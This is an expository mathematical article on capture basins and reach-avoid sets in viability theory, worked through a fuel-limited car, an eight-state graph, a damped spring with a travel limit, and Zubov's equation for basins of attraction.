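# Capture basins and reach-avoid sets: reaching a target while staying within limits

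## What a capture basin is

A capture basin is the set of starting states from which a system can reach a target in finite time without first leaving a permitted region. The concept belongs to viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators have developed since the late 1970s to study systems that must stay within limits. Control engineers call the same object a reach-avoid set and use it, for instance, to check whether an aircraft can meet its schedule while keeping clear of other traffic.

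In a simple example, a driver low on fuel wants to reach a filling station before the tank runs dry. The capture basin is the set of all combinations of distance and fuel from which some way of driving gets the car there. From any other combination, the car runs out of fuel first, however the driver drives.

### States, choices and limits

A *state* describes a system at one moment. For the car, it is enough to know the kilometres of road left to the station and the litres of fuel left in the tank. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. In a textbook physics problem, the present state x(t) determines its rate of change x′(t), and usually the whole future. Mathematicians write this as a differential equation, x′(t) = f(x(t)).

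A car with a driver does not fit that form, because the same distance and fuel can lead to different futures. A *differential inclusion*, written x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), allows for this. F(x) is the set of velocities available in state x, and the system may follow any one of them at each moment. An *evolution* is one possible course of the system over time from a given starting state. When there are choices, many evolutions can start from the same state.

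The notation does not show who or what chooses. In *Overview and Organization*, the opening chapter of *Viability Theory: New Directions* by Aubin, Alexandre Bayen and Patrick Saint-Pierre, Aubin (2011) distinguishes controls, which somebody sets, from "tyches", disturbances that nobody commands. For example, a driver's speed is a control and a headwind is a tyche.

In this example, the driver can travel in either direction at any speed up to 100 km/h, or stop and switch off the engine. The car is most economical at 60 km/h, when it burns 6 litres per 100 km. Above that speed, consumption rises, reaching 10 litres per 100 km at 100 km/h. The model covers only the trip, not filling the tank.

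The *permitted region*, K, is the set of states the system must stay in until it reaches the target. For the car, these are all the states with some fuel in the tank. Writers on viability theory also call K the environment or the constraint set. The *target*, C, is the set of states to reach, and it lies inside K. For the car, these are the states in which it is at the station with some fuel left.

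### The capture basin

The capture basin Capt(K, C) contains every state from which at least one evolution reaches C in finite time without leaving K first. For example, a car 50 km from the station with 4 litres in the tank can drive at a steady 60 km/h, burn 3 litres and arrive after 50 minutes. At 100 km/h, it runs out of fuel after 24 minutes, 10 km short. This state still belongs to the capture basin because one successful evolution is enough. With 2 litres at the same distance, the state is outside the basin because even the most economical driving takes 3 litres.

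A comparison of two times makes the definition exact. The *hitting time* of an evolution is the first moment at which it enters C, and the *exit time* is the first moment at which it leaves K. Either is infinite if the event never happens. A state x belongs to Capt(K, C) when some evolution x(·) starting at x satisfies

hitting time of C < ∞ and hitting time of C ≤ exit time from K.

For the car driven at 60 km/h, the hitting time is 50 minutes. The exit time is a little under 67 minutes, which is how long the fuel would last if the driver continued past the station at the same speed.

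The hitting time must be finite because the inequality alone would count a driver who pulls over and switches off the engine as a success. That driver never arrives and never runs out of fuel, so both times are infinite and the inequality holds. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, a set of lecture notes by Aubin (1999), uses the inequality without requiring a finite hitting time, but several of its main results assume that K is a *repeller*, a set that every evolution starting in it leaves in finite time. The car's permitted region is not a repeller, because the driver can switch off the engine. If the engine had to idle at every stop, every tank would eventually empty and K would be a repeller.

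Membership in the basin doesn't depend on what happens after arrival, so the system may leave K immediately after it touches C. A state already in C also belongs to the basin, with a hitting time of zero. In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014), a vehicle that starts inside its target "has immediately succeeded".

If the task has a deadline T, the capture basin Capt(K, C, T) contains the states from which at least one evolution reaches C within time T without leaving K first. Suppose the station closes in half an hour. From 50 km away, the driver must now hold 100 km/h all the way, which takes more than 5 litres, so the car with 4 litres is no longer in the basin, although without the deadline it could have arrived in 50 minutes. From 30 km away, the deadline makes no difference, because 60 km/h is fast enough. A longer deadline can only enlarge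 the set. When T = 0 the set is just C, and the union of the sets for all finite deadlines is Capt(K, C).

### The neighbouring sets

Several other sets are defined from the same elements as the capture basin, and confusing them with it leads to errors. The definitions of those that involve K follow *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011), the second chapter of the same book.

The *viability kernel*, Viab(K), involves no target and contains the states from which at least one evolution stays in K forever. For the car, it is the whole of K, since a driver with any fuel left can save that fuel by parking. If the engine had to idle while parked, the viability kernel would be empty. In other words, K would be a repeller.

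The *viability kernel with target*, Viab(K, C), contains the states from which at least one evolution either stays in K forever or stays in K until it reaches C. A car 50 km from the station with one litre of fuel is in this set because the driver can switch off the engine and keep the litre, but it is not in the capture basin because the driver cannot reach the station. Aubin describes the differences between the two sets as "a priori futile or subtle". The sets are equal when no evolution can stay in K forever without reaching C, as when the driver cannot switch off the engine.

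The *absorption basin*, Abs(K, C), contains the states from which every evolution reaches C in finite time without leaving K first. If the driver is free to choose, this basin is just the target, since from anywhere else the driver could choose not to go there. It is more useful when disturbances, rather than the driver, determine which evolution occurs. For example, a car might always head for the station while traffic sets its speed, anywhere between 60 and 100 km/h. From 50 km away, a car with more than 5 litres arrives however fast or slow the traffic is, so it belongs to the absorption basin. With 4 litres it arrives only if the traffic is slow enough, so it belongs to the capture basin but not the absorption basin. The two basins coincide if only one evolution starts from each state.

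In the older theory of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or set of states on which a system settles. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the system, following its own dynamics, converges to the attractor as time goes to infinity. Suppose the car's driver is replaced by an autopilot that halves the remaining distance every half hour, and fuel is ignored. A car 50 km from the station is then 25 km away after half an hour, 12.5 km away after an hour, and so on. Every point on the road lies in the station's basin of attraction, but the car never reaches the station unless it starts there. Aubin contrasts capture, which requires arrival in finite time, with the study of attractors, which has usually concerned arrival in the limit since Alexandr Lyapunov's work of 1892.

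All these definitions first fix a property of evolutions, such as staying in K until reaching C, and then identify the starting states from which at least one evolution, or every evolution, has that property. Aubin calls this the "inverse approach". The direct approach would be to choose a starting state and follow the evolutions from it, which may produce a lot of useless information.

### Two kinds of goal

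Some goals involve converging on a state. For example, a heating system brings a cold room towards 20 degrees, which an attractor and its basin describe naturally. Other goals involve staying within limits. Aubin gives the example of the physiologist Claude Bernard's constancy of the internal milieu, which Walter Cannon later took up under the name homeostasis. An animal keeps its temperature and blood chemistry within bounds for as long as it lives, without necessarily approaching any particular value. The viability kernel suits goals of this kind.

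Aubin argues that the physical sciences favoured attractors and their basins at the expense of transient evolutions, meaning what a system does before it settles into its long-run behaviour, although transients are everywhere in economics and biology. This is a partisan complaint about emphasis, but an economist or a biologist might reasonably share it. For example, a fishery may recover in the long run, but only after the fleet has gone bankrupt.

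Engineers call a requirement that something bad never happens a *safety* requirement, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness* requirement. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the set that corresponds to each. The set for safety is the viability kernel, which the paper calls the "safe set". The set for liveness is the "reach set", the states from which the system can get to the target with no limits on the way. The reach-avoid set covers both requirements together, which many practical problems in robotics involve.

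The driver's errand also combines two goals. The driver must reach the pump without running out of fuel on the way, and the errand ends there. Describing it only in terms of attraction omits the fuel limit and the moment of completion. If the only requirement is to stay in K, there is no destination, and a permanently parked car meets the requirement. The question is whether a single object, the capture basin, can express both kinds of goal.

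### Where the names come from

By Aubin's account, viability theory started in 1976 as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became the differential inclusion x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), and necessity became the constraint x(t) ∈ K. Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, date the viability kernel to a 1985 meeting in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan. Targets entered the theory soon afterwards. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, looked for "bridges" along which at least one trajectory, or every trajectory, leaves an initial set and reaches a target. Quincampoix (1990), in *Differential Inclusions and Target Problems*, asked which initial conditions allow a system to reach a target, and Aubin credits him with the concept of a viability kernel with target. Capture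 basins appear in the title of Aubin's 2001 paper, *Viability Kernels and Capture Basins of Sets Under Differential Inclusions*. His 2002 conference paper of the same name lists stopping-time problems, dynamical games and hybrid control systems among the uses.

The term "reach-avoid" arose separately in control engineering, and several engineering papers note that a reach-avoid set and a capture basin are the same thing. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) describes the reach-avoid problem without randomness as finding the states from which at least one control strategy steers the system to a target while avoiding certain obstacles, and calls the solution the "capture basin". *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022) also equates the two.

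A reach-avoid set matches a capture basin exactly only when there is no disturbance. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, studied aircraft flying through wind. Their reach-avoid set contains the states from which some strategy succeeds against every possible disturbance, whereas a capture basin requires only one successful evolution. Suppose a headwind can add up to 2 litres per 100 km to the car's consumption. From 50 km away, 3.5 litres is enough for the capture basin, since the car would arrive on a calm day, but the stricter set requires more than 4 litres. Aubin calls the stricter set the guaranteed absorption basin. Margellos and Lygeros also distinguish being in the target at time T from reaching it at some time up to T. Only the second version, without disturbance, corresponds to Capt(K, C, T).

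Readers who go to the original papers should check the notation each time:

- In the 1999 lectures Aubin writes Capt with K as a superscript and calls the set the "viable-capture basin", keeping plain "capture basin" for the case with no permitted region. The second place in the brackets there can hold a deadline instead of a target.
- Turriff and Broucke, in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, a conference paper of 2009, write Capt(K, C) but still say "viable capture basin".
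- *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) has Y for the permitted region and Z for the target.
- Margellos and Lygeros write R for the set to reach and A for the set to avoid, so their A is the outside of K.
- In the 1987 paper Aubin uses K for the initial set, which the trajectories are supposed to leave.

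## Eight states: computing a capture basin by hand

When a system has only a few states, pencil and paper are enough to find its capture basin and the neighbouring sets. The system in this example has eight states, named by letters, and time passes in steps. At each step, the system makes one of these moves:

- from g to t
- from b to t or a
- from a to b
- from f to t or h
- from c to c (it stays put) or d
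- from d to h
- from t to d
- from h to t

The target C contains the single state t. The only forbidden state is h, so the permitted region K contains the other seven. An evolution is an endless walk that follows these moves. The move out of t doesn't affect the capture basin, which depends only on what happens up to arrival, but it will matter for the viability kernel. The move out of h lets the system reach the target by passing through the forbidden state.

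### Growing and shrinking

To find the capture basin, start from the target and work backwards. The permitted states with a move into {t} are g, b and f. State h also has one, but it lies outside K. Adding the three permitted states gives {t, g, b, f}. The only other permitted state with a move into this larger set is a, which leads to b. Once a has joined, the growth stops, because c leads only to itself and to d, and d leads only to h. So

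Capt(K, C) = {t, g, b, f, a}.

Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, credit this procedure to Patrick Saint-Pierre and write it as

Cₙ₊₁ = K ∩ (Cₙ ∪ the predecessors of Cₙ), starting from C₀ = C.

A predecessor of a set is a state with at least one move into that set. Aubin and Lesne apply the procedure to physical energy landscapes to look for the low-lying states from which a system can climb to a given height in a given time. Control engineers use the same backward computation. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), each round enlarges the target set while keeping it within the safety constraint.

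The procedure works backwards instead of following evolutions forwards. This helps even on this small graph, which has infinitely many evolutions because a system starting at b can go round the loop between b and a any number of times before moving to t. Aubin adds that a simulation covers a finite number of steps, so it cannot confirm that an evolution stays in K forever. The backward method can need a lot of memory, though. For a continuous system it uses a grid of points, which becomes very large once the state has more than four or five dimensions.

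The viability kernel with target, Viab(K, C), calls for the opposite procedure. Start with the whole of K and strike out any state, other than the target, that has no move into what remains. State d goes first because its only move leads to h. Every other state then passes the test, including c, which can move to itself. So

Viab(K, C) = {t, g, b, f, a, c}.

The plain viability kernel has no target, so t has to pass the test too. State d is again removed first, then t, because it leads only to d, and then g and f, because they can stay in K only by going through t. This leaves Viab(K) = {a, b, c}. The system can alternate between a and b forever.

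We build the absorption basin from {t} as we did the capture basin, but add a state only if all of its moves lead into the set. State g qualifies, but f does not, because it can move to h. States a and b do not qualify either, because the system can alternate between them and never reach t. So Abs(K, C) = {t, g}.

| State | Moves to | Capt(K, C) | Viab(K, C) | Viab(K) | Abs(K, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
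| t | d | yes | yes | no | yes |
| g | t | yes | yes | no | yes |
| b | t, a | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a | b | yes | yes | yes | no |
| f | t, h | yes | yes | no | no |
| c | c, d | no | yes | yes | no |
| d | h | no | no | no | no |
| h | t | no | no | no | no |

### Two solutions of one equation

The capture basin and the viability kernel with target both solve the equation

X = C ∪ (K ∩ Pre(X)),

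where Pre(X) stands for the predecessors of X. In words, X consists of the target and the permitted states that have a move into X. Mathematicians call a solution a *fixed point*, because applying the right-hand side to X gives X back.

*Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance* (Krook, Malik and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of this equation for robots that disturbances can push off course. Enlarging X on the right-hand side never shrinks the result. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a least fixed point, which every other solution contains, and a greatest one, which contains every other solution.

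Repeated substitution finds both fixed points. Substituting the empty set into the right-hand side gives {t}, and repeating this gives {t, g, b, f} and then {t, g, b, f, a}, which doesn't change further. This is the least fixed point, the capture basin. Starting instead from all eight states gives K and then {t, g, b, f, a, c}, which also doesn't change further. This is the greatest fixed point, the viability kernel with target. Krook and colleagues warn that the substitution may never finish if there are infinitely many states.

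On this graph the equation has exactly two solutions, which differ only in c. Since c can move to itself, including c in X gives it a move into X, so the equation holds. The equation also holds if c is left out, because neither c nor d is then in X. The least fixed point contains only states connected to t by a finite chain of permitted moves, so it excludes c. The greatest fixed point contains every state that the test never removes, so it includes c. The capture basin is the least fixed point because its definition requires reaching the target in finite time.

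### Succeeding without surviving

From f or g, the system can succeed but cannot survive. From g, it reaches t in one step and then has to go on to d and h. This is not a problem if the task ends at t. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must not enter an intersection until it reaches a state where conflicting traffic can see it. Once the vehicle is visible, it may enter, so requiring it to stay out forever would misstate the rule.

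The system can stay at c forever without breaking the limits, but no permitted route leads from c to t.

State c also shows why a designer cannot check separately whether the system can reach t and whether it can stay in K, and then combine the answers. If we ignore the limit, the system can reach t from all eight states, including c, where it goes through d and h. It can stay in K forever only from a, b and c, so these are the states that pass both tests. Compared with the capture basin, this set wrongly includes c and omits t, g and f. One evolution from c reaches t and another stays in K, but no single evolution does both. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* describes both kinds of error for continuous systems.

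### Postponing arrival forever

Knowing the capture basin is not quite enough to reach the target. Suppose a controller follows the rule "never leave the basin". At b, the moves to t and to a both obey this rule, so the controller can send the system back and forth between b and a forever without reaching the target.

Aubin's *regulation map* leaves the same gap. For each state of Viab(K, C) outside the target, the map lists the moves that keep the system in Viab(K, C). On the graph it removes two moves, from f to h and from c to d. Whatever the system then does from any of the six states, it stays in K forever or until it reaches t. But the map still allows the move from b to a, and it allows c to repeat forever. (In continuous time, a condition on the directions of motion at the edge of the set does the same work as this list of moves.)

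We can fix this by numbering each state with the round of the backward computation in which it joined the basin, which gives 0 for t, 1 for g, b and f, and 2 for a. This number is the fewest steps in which the system can reach t without leaving K. If every move must lower the number, the controller can no longer move from b to a, because that would raise it from 1 to 2. From a, the system goes to b and then to t.

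The argument works on any finite graph, because a whole number cannot keep decreasing without going below zero. *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (2025) likewise sorts the states from which a controller can win by the number of stages left, and concludes that the target is eventually reached because every step makes progress.

*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to games in which an opponent tries to prevent arrival. Its *ranking certificate* assigns each state a number. At any state outside the target whose number is zero or more, the player must have at least one move that lowers the number by at least 1 without making it negative. If it is the opponent's turn, every move must do this. The player then wins from any of these states by always choosing a move that meets this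 condition, without remembering earlier play. On the eight-state graph, which has no opponent, the round numbers form such a certificate once c, d and h are given any negative number.

With infinitely many states, arrival can be certain even when there is no upper limit on how long it takes. In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples, the opponent first picks any number, and the player then subtracts 1 each turn until the result is negative. The player always wins, but no ranking certificate exists, because it would have to give the starting state a number that limits the length of the game, and the opponent can always pick a larger one.

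### The union identity

The graph suggests a general relation between the capture basin and the viability kernel with target:

Viab(K, C) = Viab(K \ C) ∪ Capt(K, C).

Here K \ C is the permitted region with the target removed. To prove the identity, take a state in Viab(K, C) and an evolution from it that meets the definition of Viab(K, C). If the evolution reaches C without leaving K first, the state is in the capture basin. Otherwise, the evolution stays in K forever and never enters C, so the state is in Viab(K \ C). Conversely, an evolution of either kind meets the definition of Viab(K, C) directly. Aubin gives a longer proof that uses complements.

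In this graph, K \ C is {g, b, a, f, c, d}. Shrinking it removes d, g and f and leaves {a, b, c}. The union with {t, g, b, f, a} is {t, g, b, f, a, c}, as expected. States a and b are in both sets because from them the system can either reach the target or put off reaching it forever.

If K \ C is a repeller, Viab(K \ C) is empty, so the capture basin equals Viab(K, C). Aubin gives this condition as sufficient, and the graph shows that it is not necessary. Without c's move to itself, the system could still alternate between a and b forever, so K \ C would not be a repeller. Yet the capture basin and Viab(K, C) would both be {t, g, b, f, a}. The two sets differ only when, from some state, the system can stay in K \ C forever but cannot reach the target without leaving K.

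### The two-sided fixed point

A theorem from a report by Aubin and Catté (2002), *Bilateral Fixed-point and Algebraic Properties of Viability Kernels and Capture Basins*, identifies the capture basin by two conditions. It is the only set D lying between C and K for which

D = Capt(D, C) and D = Capt(K, D).

The condition D = Capt(D, C) means that the system can reach the target from every state in D without leaving D. The condition D = Capt(K, D) means that the system cannot enter D from a permitted state outside D without first leaving K.

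The capture basin meets both conditions. If an evolution succeeds, the rest of it also succeeds from each state it passes through, so it stays in the basin until it reaches the target. If the system can reach the basin from some permitted state without leaving K, it can continue from there to the target, so the starting state is also in the basin.

The proof that no other set meets both conditions takes two lines. Enlarging the permitted region or the target can only enlarge a capture basin. Since C ⊂ D ⊂ K, it follows that

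Capt(K, C) ⊂ Capt(K, D) = D = Capt(D, C) ⊂ Capt(K, C).

The chain begins and ends with the same set, so D must equal that set. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems*, a later chapter of the 2011 book, also applies this argument to the viability kernel with target and the absorption basin, because the argument requires only that the set lie between C and K and grow with both.

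On the graph, only {t, g, b, f, a} meets both conditions. The set {t, g} fails only the second, since the system can enter it from b, f and a. The set {t, g, b, f, a, c} fails only the first, since the system cannot reach t from c without leaving the set.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* describes a practical use of the theorem. A program can stop the backward computation after some number of rounds, save the set it has found, and later resume with that set as the new target, which lets it switch between coarse and fine grids partway through. On the graph, one round from {t} gives {t, g, b, f}, and one round from that set gives the whole basin.

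Aubin's chapter also describes the capture basin in words, as the largest subset of K that is "viable outside C". The chapter defines a set as viable outside C if, from each of its states, the system can stay in the set forever or until it reaches C. On the graph, {t, g, b, f, a, c} meets this definition but is larger than the capture basin. The verbal description is correct when K \ C is a repeller, while the equations hold without that assumption.

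### The complement rule

To show that a state lies outside the capture basin, we have to rule out every evolution from it. An *invariance kernel* describes this kind of condition on every evolution. Inv(K, C) is the set of states from which every evolution stays in K, either forever or until it reaches C. On the graph, it is {t, g, b, a}.

Write X for the set of all states. The complement rule is

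X \ Capt(K, C) = Inv(X \ C, X \ K).

On the right-hand side, the region to stay in is everything outside C, and the forbidden states serve as the target. The rule holds because a state is outside the capture basin when every evolution from it either never reaches C or leaves K first. In both cases the evolution stays out of C, either forever or until it enters a forbidden state.

For the graph, the right-hand side contains the states from which every evolution avoids t, at least until it has visited h. These are c, d and h, the three states outside the capture basin. State f is not included because the system can go directly from f to t.

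By a companion rule, the states outside Viab(K, C) form the absorption basin Abs(X \ C, X \ K), the set of states from which every evolution enters a forbidden state before it can reach the target. On the graph, these states are d and h. From d, the system must eventually enter h, but from c it can avoid h indefinitely.

### Until and weak until

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for describing what happens during an evolution. Two of its operators correspond closely to the sets computed here. Krook and colleagues give the standard definitions. "K until C" is true of an evolution if it reaches C at some step and is in K at every step before that. "K weak-until C" is true of those evolutions and of any that stay in K forever.

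The capture basin therefore contains the states from which at least one evolution satisfies "K until C", and the absorption basin contains those from which every evolution does. Viab(K, C) contains the states from which at least one evolution satisfies "K weak-until C". Neither operator can express a time limit, so a task with a deadline needs a timed version of the language.

The evolution that stays at c forever satisfies "weak until" but not "until". The evolution that goes from c through d and h to t satisfies neither, although it reaches the target. The evolution that goes from b straight to t satisfies both, whatever happens afterwards.

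### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. If a sequence violates a *safety* property, it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. A property is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states can be continued in some way that satisfies it.

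"K weak-until C" is a safety property. An evolution violates it by entering h before t, and moving on from h to t does not undo the violation. "Eventually C" is a liveness property, because a sequence can still continue to t however long it has stayed away. "K until C" is not a safety property, because an evolution that stays at c forever violates it without any identifiable point of failure. No finite stay at c is beyond repair in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because their definition allows any sequence of states, including ones the graph does not permit. "K until C" is not a liveness property either, because an evolution that enters h before t is beyond repair.

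"Until" is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a mixed property. An evolution satisfies "K until C" exactly when it satisfies "K weak-until C" and "eventually C".

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the given one. For "K until C", that is "K weak-until C", which adds only the evolutions that stay in K \ C forever. These same evolutions account for the Viab(K \ C) term in the union identity. They also show that, with at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so the existence of a split is not very informative by itself. The split of "K until C" is informative because its two parts are recognisable goals, staying within limits and reaching the target.

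The two parts also need different kinds of proof. According to Alpern and Schneider, a proof of safety relies on an invariant, which stays true at every step, while a proof of liveness relies on a quantity that cannot decrease forever. A successful controller on the eight-state graph needs both an invariant, which is that the state stays in the basin, and a decreasing quantity, which is the number of steps left.

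Manolios and Trefler describe Alpern and Schneider's account as a linear-time characterization, meaning that it applies to one evolution at a time. A state belongs to the capture basin when a single evolution from it has both the safety property and the liveness property. State c is excluded because one evolution from it has the safety property and another has the liveness property, but none has both.

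The absorption basin's condition applies to every evolution, so its two parts can be checked separately. Every evolution from t, g, b and a satisfies "K weak-until C". Every evolution from t, g, f, d and h eventually reaches t, if visits to h are allowed. Only t and g are on both lists, so they make up the absorption basin.

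## A damped spring with a limit on its travel: capture basins and basins of attraction

A weight on a spring, slowed by friction, settles to rest wherever it starts. In units that make the mass, the stiffness and the friction coefficient all equal to 1, its displacement x obeys

x″ + x′ + x = 0.

The state is the pair (x, v), where v = x′ is the velocity. The rest point (0, 0) is the only attractor, and its basin of attraction is the whole plane. Suppose the weight must stay within distance 1 of its rest position. The permitted region K is then the set of states with |x| ≤ 1, at any velocity.

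### How far the weight swings

Suppose the weight is at x = 0 when a blow gives it a velocity v₀ > 0. The solution of the equation is

x(t) = (v₀/ω) e^(−t/2) sin ωt, where ω = √3/2 ≈ 0.866.

The weight is furthest out when its velocity is zero. Differentiating gives the condition tan ωt = 2ω = √3, so ωt = π/3 and t ≈ 1.21. Since sin(π/3) equals ω, the two cancel, and the peak is

v₀ e^(−π/(3√3)) ≈ 0.546 v₀.

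The first swing stays within the limit if v₀ is at most 1/0.546 ≈ 1.83. Later swings then stay within it too, because each turning point is only about 0.16 times as far out as the one before. With v₀ = 2 the peak is about 1.09, so the evolution leaves K on the way to rest, even though the start lies in the basin of attraction.

Now add a motor that can push on the weight with a force u of up to 0.5 in either direction, so that x″ + x′ + x = u. With v₀ = 2, let the motor brake with u = −0.5 until the weight stops moving outwards. Writing z = x + 0.5 turns the equation back into z″ + z′ + z = 0, with z = 0.5 and z′ = 2 at the start. The solution is

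z(t) = e^(−t/2) (0.5 cos ωt + 2.60 sin ωt).

The velocity is zero when tan ωt = 2/√3, at t ≈ 0.99. At that moment z ≈ 1.40, so the peak displacement is x ≈ 0.90. The motor can then switch off, and the weight swings back to about −0.15 and settles without exceeding the limit.

Running the braked motion backwards from x = 1, v = 0 gives v₀ ≈ 2.19, the fastest start from which the motor can keep the weight within the limit. No other use of the motor does better, because weaker braking leaves the weight moving faster at every displacement on the way out.

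### Four differences

The spring separates four differences between a basin of attraction and a capture basin.

One distinction is between approaching a state and reaching it. Let r² = x² + v². Without the motor, r² changes at the rate −2v², which is never below −2r². So r² cannot shrink faster than e^(−2t), and it never reaches zero unless it starts there. The capture basin of the exact rest point without the motor is therefore that point alone, even though its basin of attraction is the whole plane.

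If we enlarge the target slightly to the disc r ≤ 0.1, the weight reaches it from x = 0, v₀ = 1 after about 4.2 time units. Making the disc ten times smaller adds roughly 5.7 time units. The arrival time is finite for every disc, but it grows without bound as the disc shrinks to a point.

A capture basin also differs from a basin of attraction because it takes into account limits on the way to the target. The spring reaches the disc from every state when its travel is unlimited, but with the limit, it succeeds from x = 0 only if its starting speed is at most 1.83.

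A basin of attraction also describes what the system does by itself, whereas a capture basin describes what it can do under the best available choice. The start with v₀ = 2 succeeds only with the motor. The motor can also bring the weight to exact rest in finite time. For example, if the weight is at x = 0.073 and moving back towards zero at speed 0.311, a steady push of 0.5 against the motion stops it exactly at x = 0 after half a time unit. If there is no limit on travel, the motor can do this from any state. The weight first settles close to rest by itself. The force needed to stop it within a fixed time shrinks in proportion to r, so 0.5 is eventually enough.

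Finally, a system need not stay in a target after reaching it, as it would in an attractor. Suppose the weight rings a bell when it reaches x = 0.5, and let the target be the states with 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. From x = 0, the weight rings the bell if 0.546 v₀ ≥ 0.5, so v₀ must be at least 0.92. It then swings back out of the target. Even the start with v₀ = 2 succeeds, because the weight rings the bell before it breaks the limit. This target contains no attractor, so no basin of attraction corresponds to the task. For other tasks, such as bringing a fish stock back to a safe level, it also matters whether the system can stay in the target afterwards.

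| Task | Motor | Limit | Starting speeds at x = 0 that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converge to rest | no | no | all |
| Converge to rest | no | yes | up to 1.83 |
| Reach the disc r ≤ 0.1 | no | no | all |
| Reach the disc r ≤ 0.1 | no | yes | up to 1.83 |
| Reach exact rest | no | yes or no | only 0 |
| Reach exact rest | yes | no | all |
| Reach exact rest | yes | yes | up to 2.19 |

### When the two notions coincide

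In the table, the evolutions that converge to rest are the same ones that reach the disc. This follows from a general theorem. Suppose a system has no control, so only one evolution starts from each state, and no constraint, so K is the whole space. Let A be a closed and bounded attractor that is *asymptotically stable*, meaning evolutions starting close to A stay close to it and converge to it. Let the target C be a neighbourhood of A inside A's basin of attraction. Then the capture basin of C is the basin of attraction of A.

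For the first half of the proof, if the evolution from some state reaches C, it then converges to A, because every state in C is in the basin of attraction. So the starting state is in the basin too. Conversely, suppose that the evolution from some state converges to A. Because C is a neighbourhood of A, it contains every state within some distance ε of A. The evolution comes within ε of A after a finite time, so it reaches C.

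The proof still works if an evolution enters C, leaves it and comes back, as long as it converges in the end.

C must be a neighbourhood, as the spring's exact rest point shows, and it must lie inside the basin of attraction. Meng and Liu (2025), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, use a model of two electrical machines on a power grid that has a stable equilibrium at the origin and an unstable one at (π/3, 0). If the target is large enough to include the unstable equilibrium, that state belongs to the capture basin with a hitting time of zero. But a system that starts there stays there, so that state is not in the origin's basin of attraction.

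The theorem still holds under a constraint if we replace the basin of attraction with the *constrained domain of attraction*, the set of states from which the system converges to A without ever leaving K. The target must lie inside this smaller set, and the proof is then the same. For the spring, the disc r ≤ 0.1 meets this condition because r never increases. The spring's viability kernel also equals the constrained domain of attraction, since a weight that stays within the limit forever also settles.

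### Zubov's equation

The spring's equation has an explicit solution, so we could find its constrained domain with a formula. Most nonlinear systems have no explicit solution, and following the evolution from one starting state at a time never covers them all. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a single equation whose solution determines the whole basin of attraction.

The idea is to charge the system for every moment it spends away from the attractor. Choose a running cost g that is zero at the attractor and positive elsewhere, and let J be the total cost along the evolution from a given state to the end of time. If the evolution does not converge, g stays above some positive level for much of the time and J is infinite. If it does converge, J is finite, provided that g is small enough near the attractor. Then put

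W = 1 − e^(−J).

W is zero at the attractor, below 1 wherever J is finite, and equal to 1 wherever J is infinite. Along an evolution, J falls at the rate g. By the chain rule, W therefore satisfies

DW · f = −g (1 − W),

where f is the velocity of the state and DW is the gradient of W. This is Zubov's equation. Camilli, Grüne and Wirth, in *Calculating the domain of attraction*, give it with the cost in a slightly different form. Under suitable conditions on the cost, it has a unique solution that vanishes at the attractor, and the basin of attraction is exactly the set where that solution is below 1.

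We can check this by hand in one dimension. The system x′ = −x + x³ has a stable rest point at 0 and unstable ones at 1 and −1, so the basin of attraction of 0 is the open interval from −1 to 1. With g = 2x², the solution on this interval is W = x². The left-hand side of the equation is then 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), as required. W reaches 1 at the edges of the basin and stays at 1 outside.

For the spring with g = x² + v², the total cost is

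J = 1.5x² + xv + v².

J is finite everywhere, so W is below 1 on the whole plane. For example, J is 4 and W is about 0.98 at x = 0, v₀ = 2.

W is also a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every evolution towards the attractor and so proves stability. Engineers have long used such functions to estimate basins of attraction. An arbitrary Lyapunov function usually gives only part of the basin, with no indication of how much is missing. Zubov's function gives the whole basin, but finding it requires solving his equation.

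### Adding a limit

W is below 1 at the start with v₀ = 2, because nothing in the cost depends on the limit. Grüne and Zidani (2015), in *Zubov’s equation for state-constrained perturbed nonlinear systems*, bring the limit in through an obstacle term h. This is a function of the state that is zero at the attractor, finite while the state is permitted, and infinite at the edge of the permitted region and beyond. Without disturbances, their total cost is

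J = the supremum, over all times t ≥ 0, of [the running cost up to t, plus h at time t].

If the evolution leaves the permitted region, h becomes infinite at that moment, and so does J. If it stays away from the edge and converges, J is finite. So W = 1 − e^(−J) is now below 1 exactly on the constrained domain of attraction.

This set excludes starting states whose evolutions touch the limit without crossing it. For the spring, it excludes the start with v₀ ≈ 1.83, whose evolution just touches x = 1. Grüne and Zidani define the permitted region without its edge because a set of the form "W below 1" never includes its boundary when W is continuous.

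The new cost satisfies

min(−DJ · f − g, J − h) = 0.

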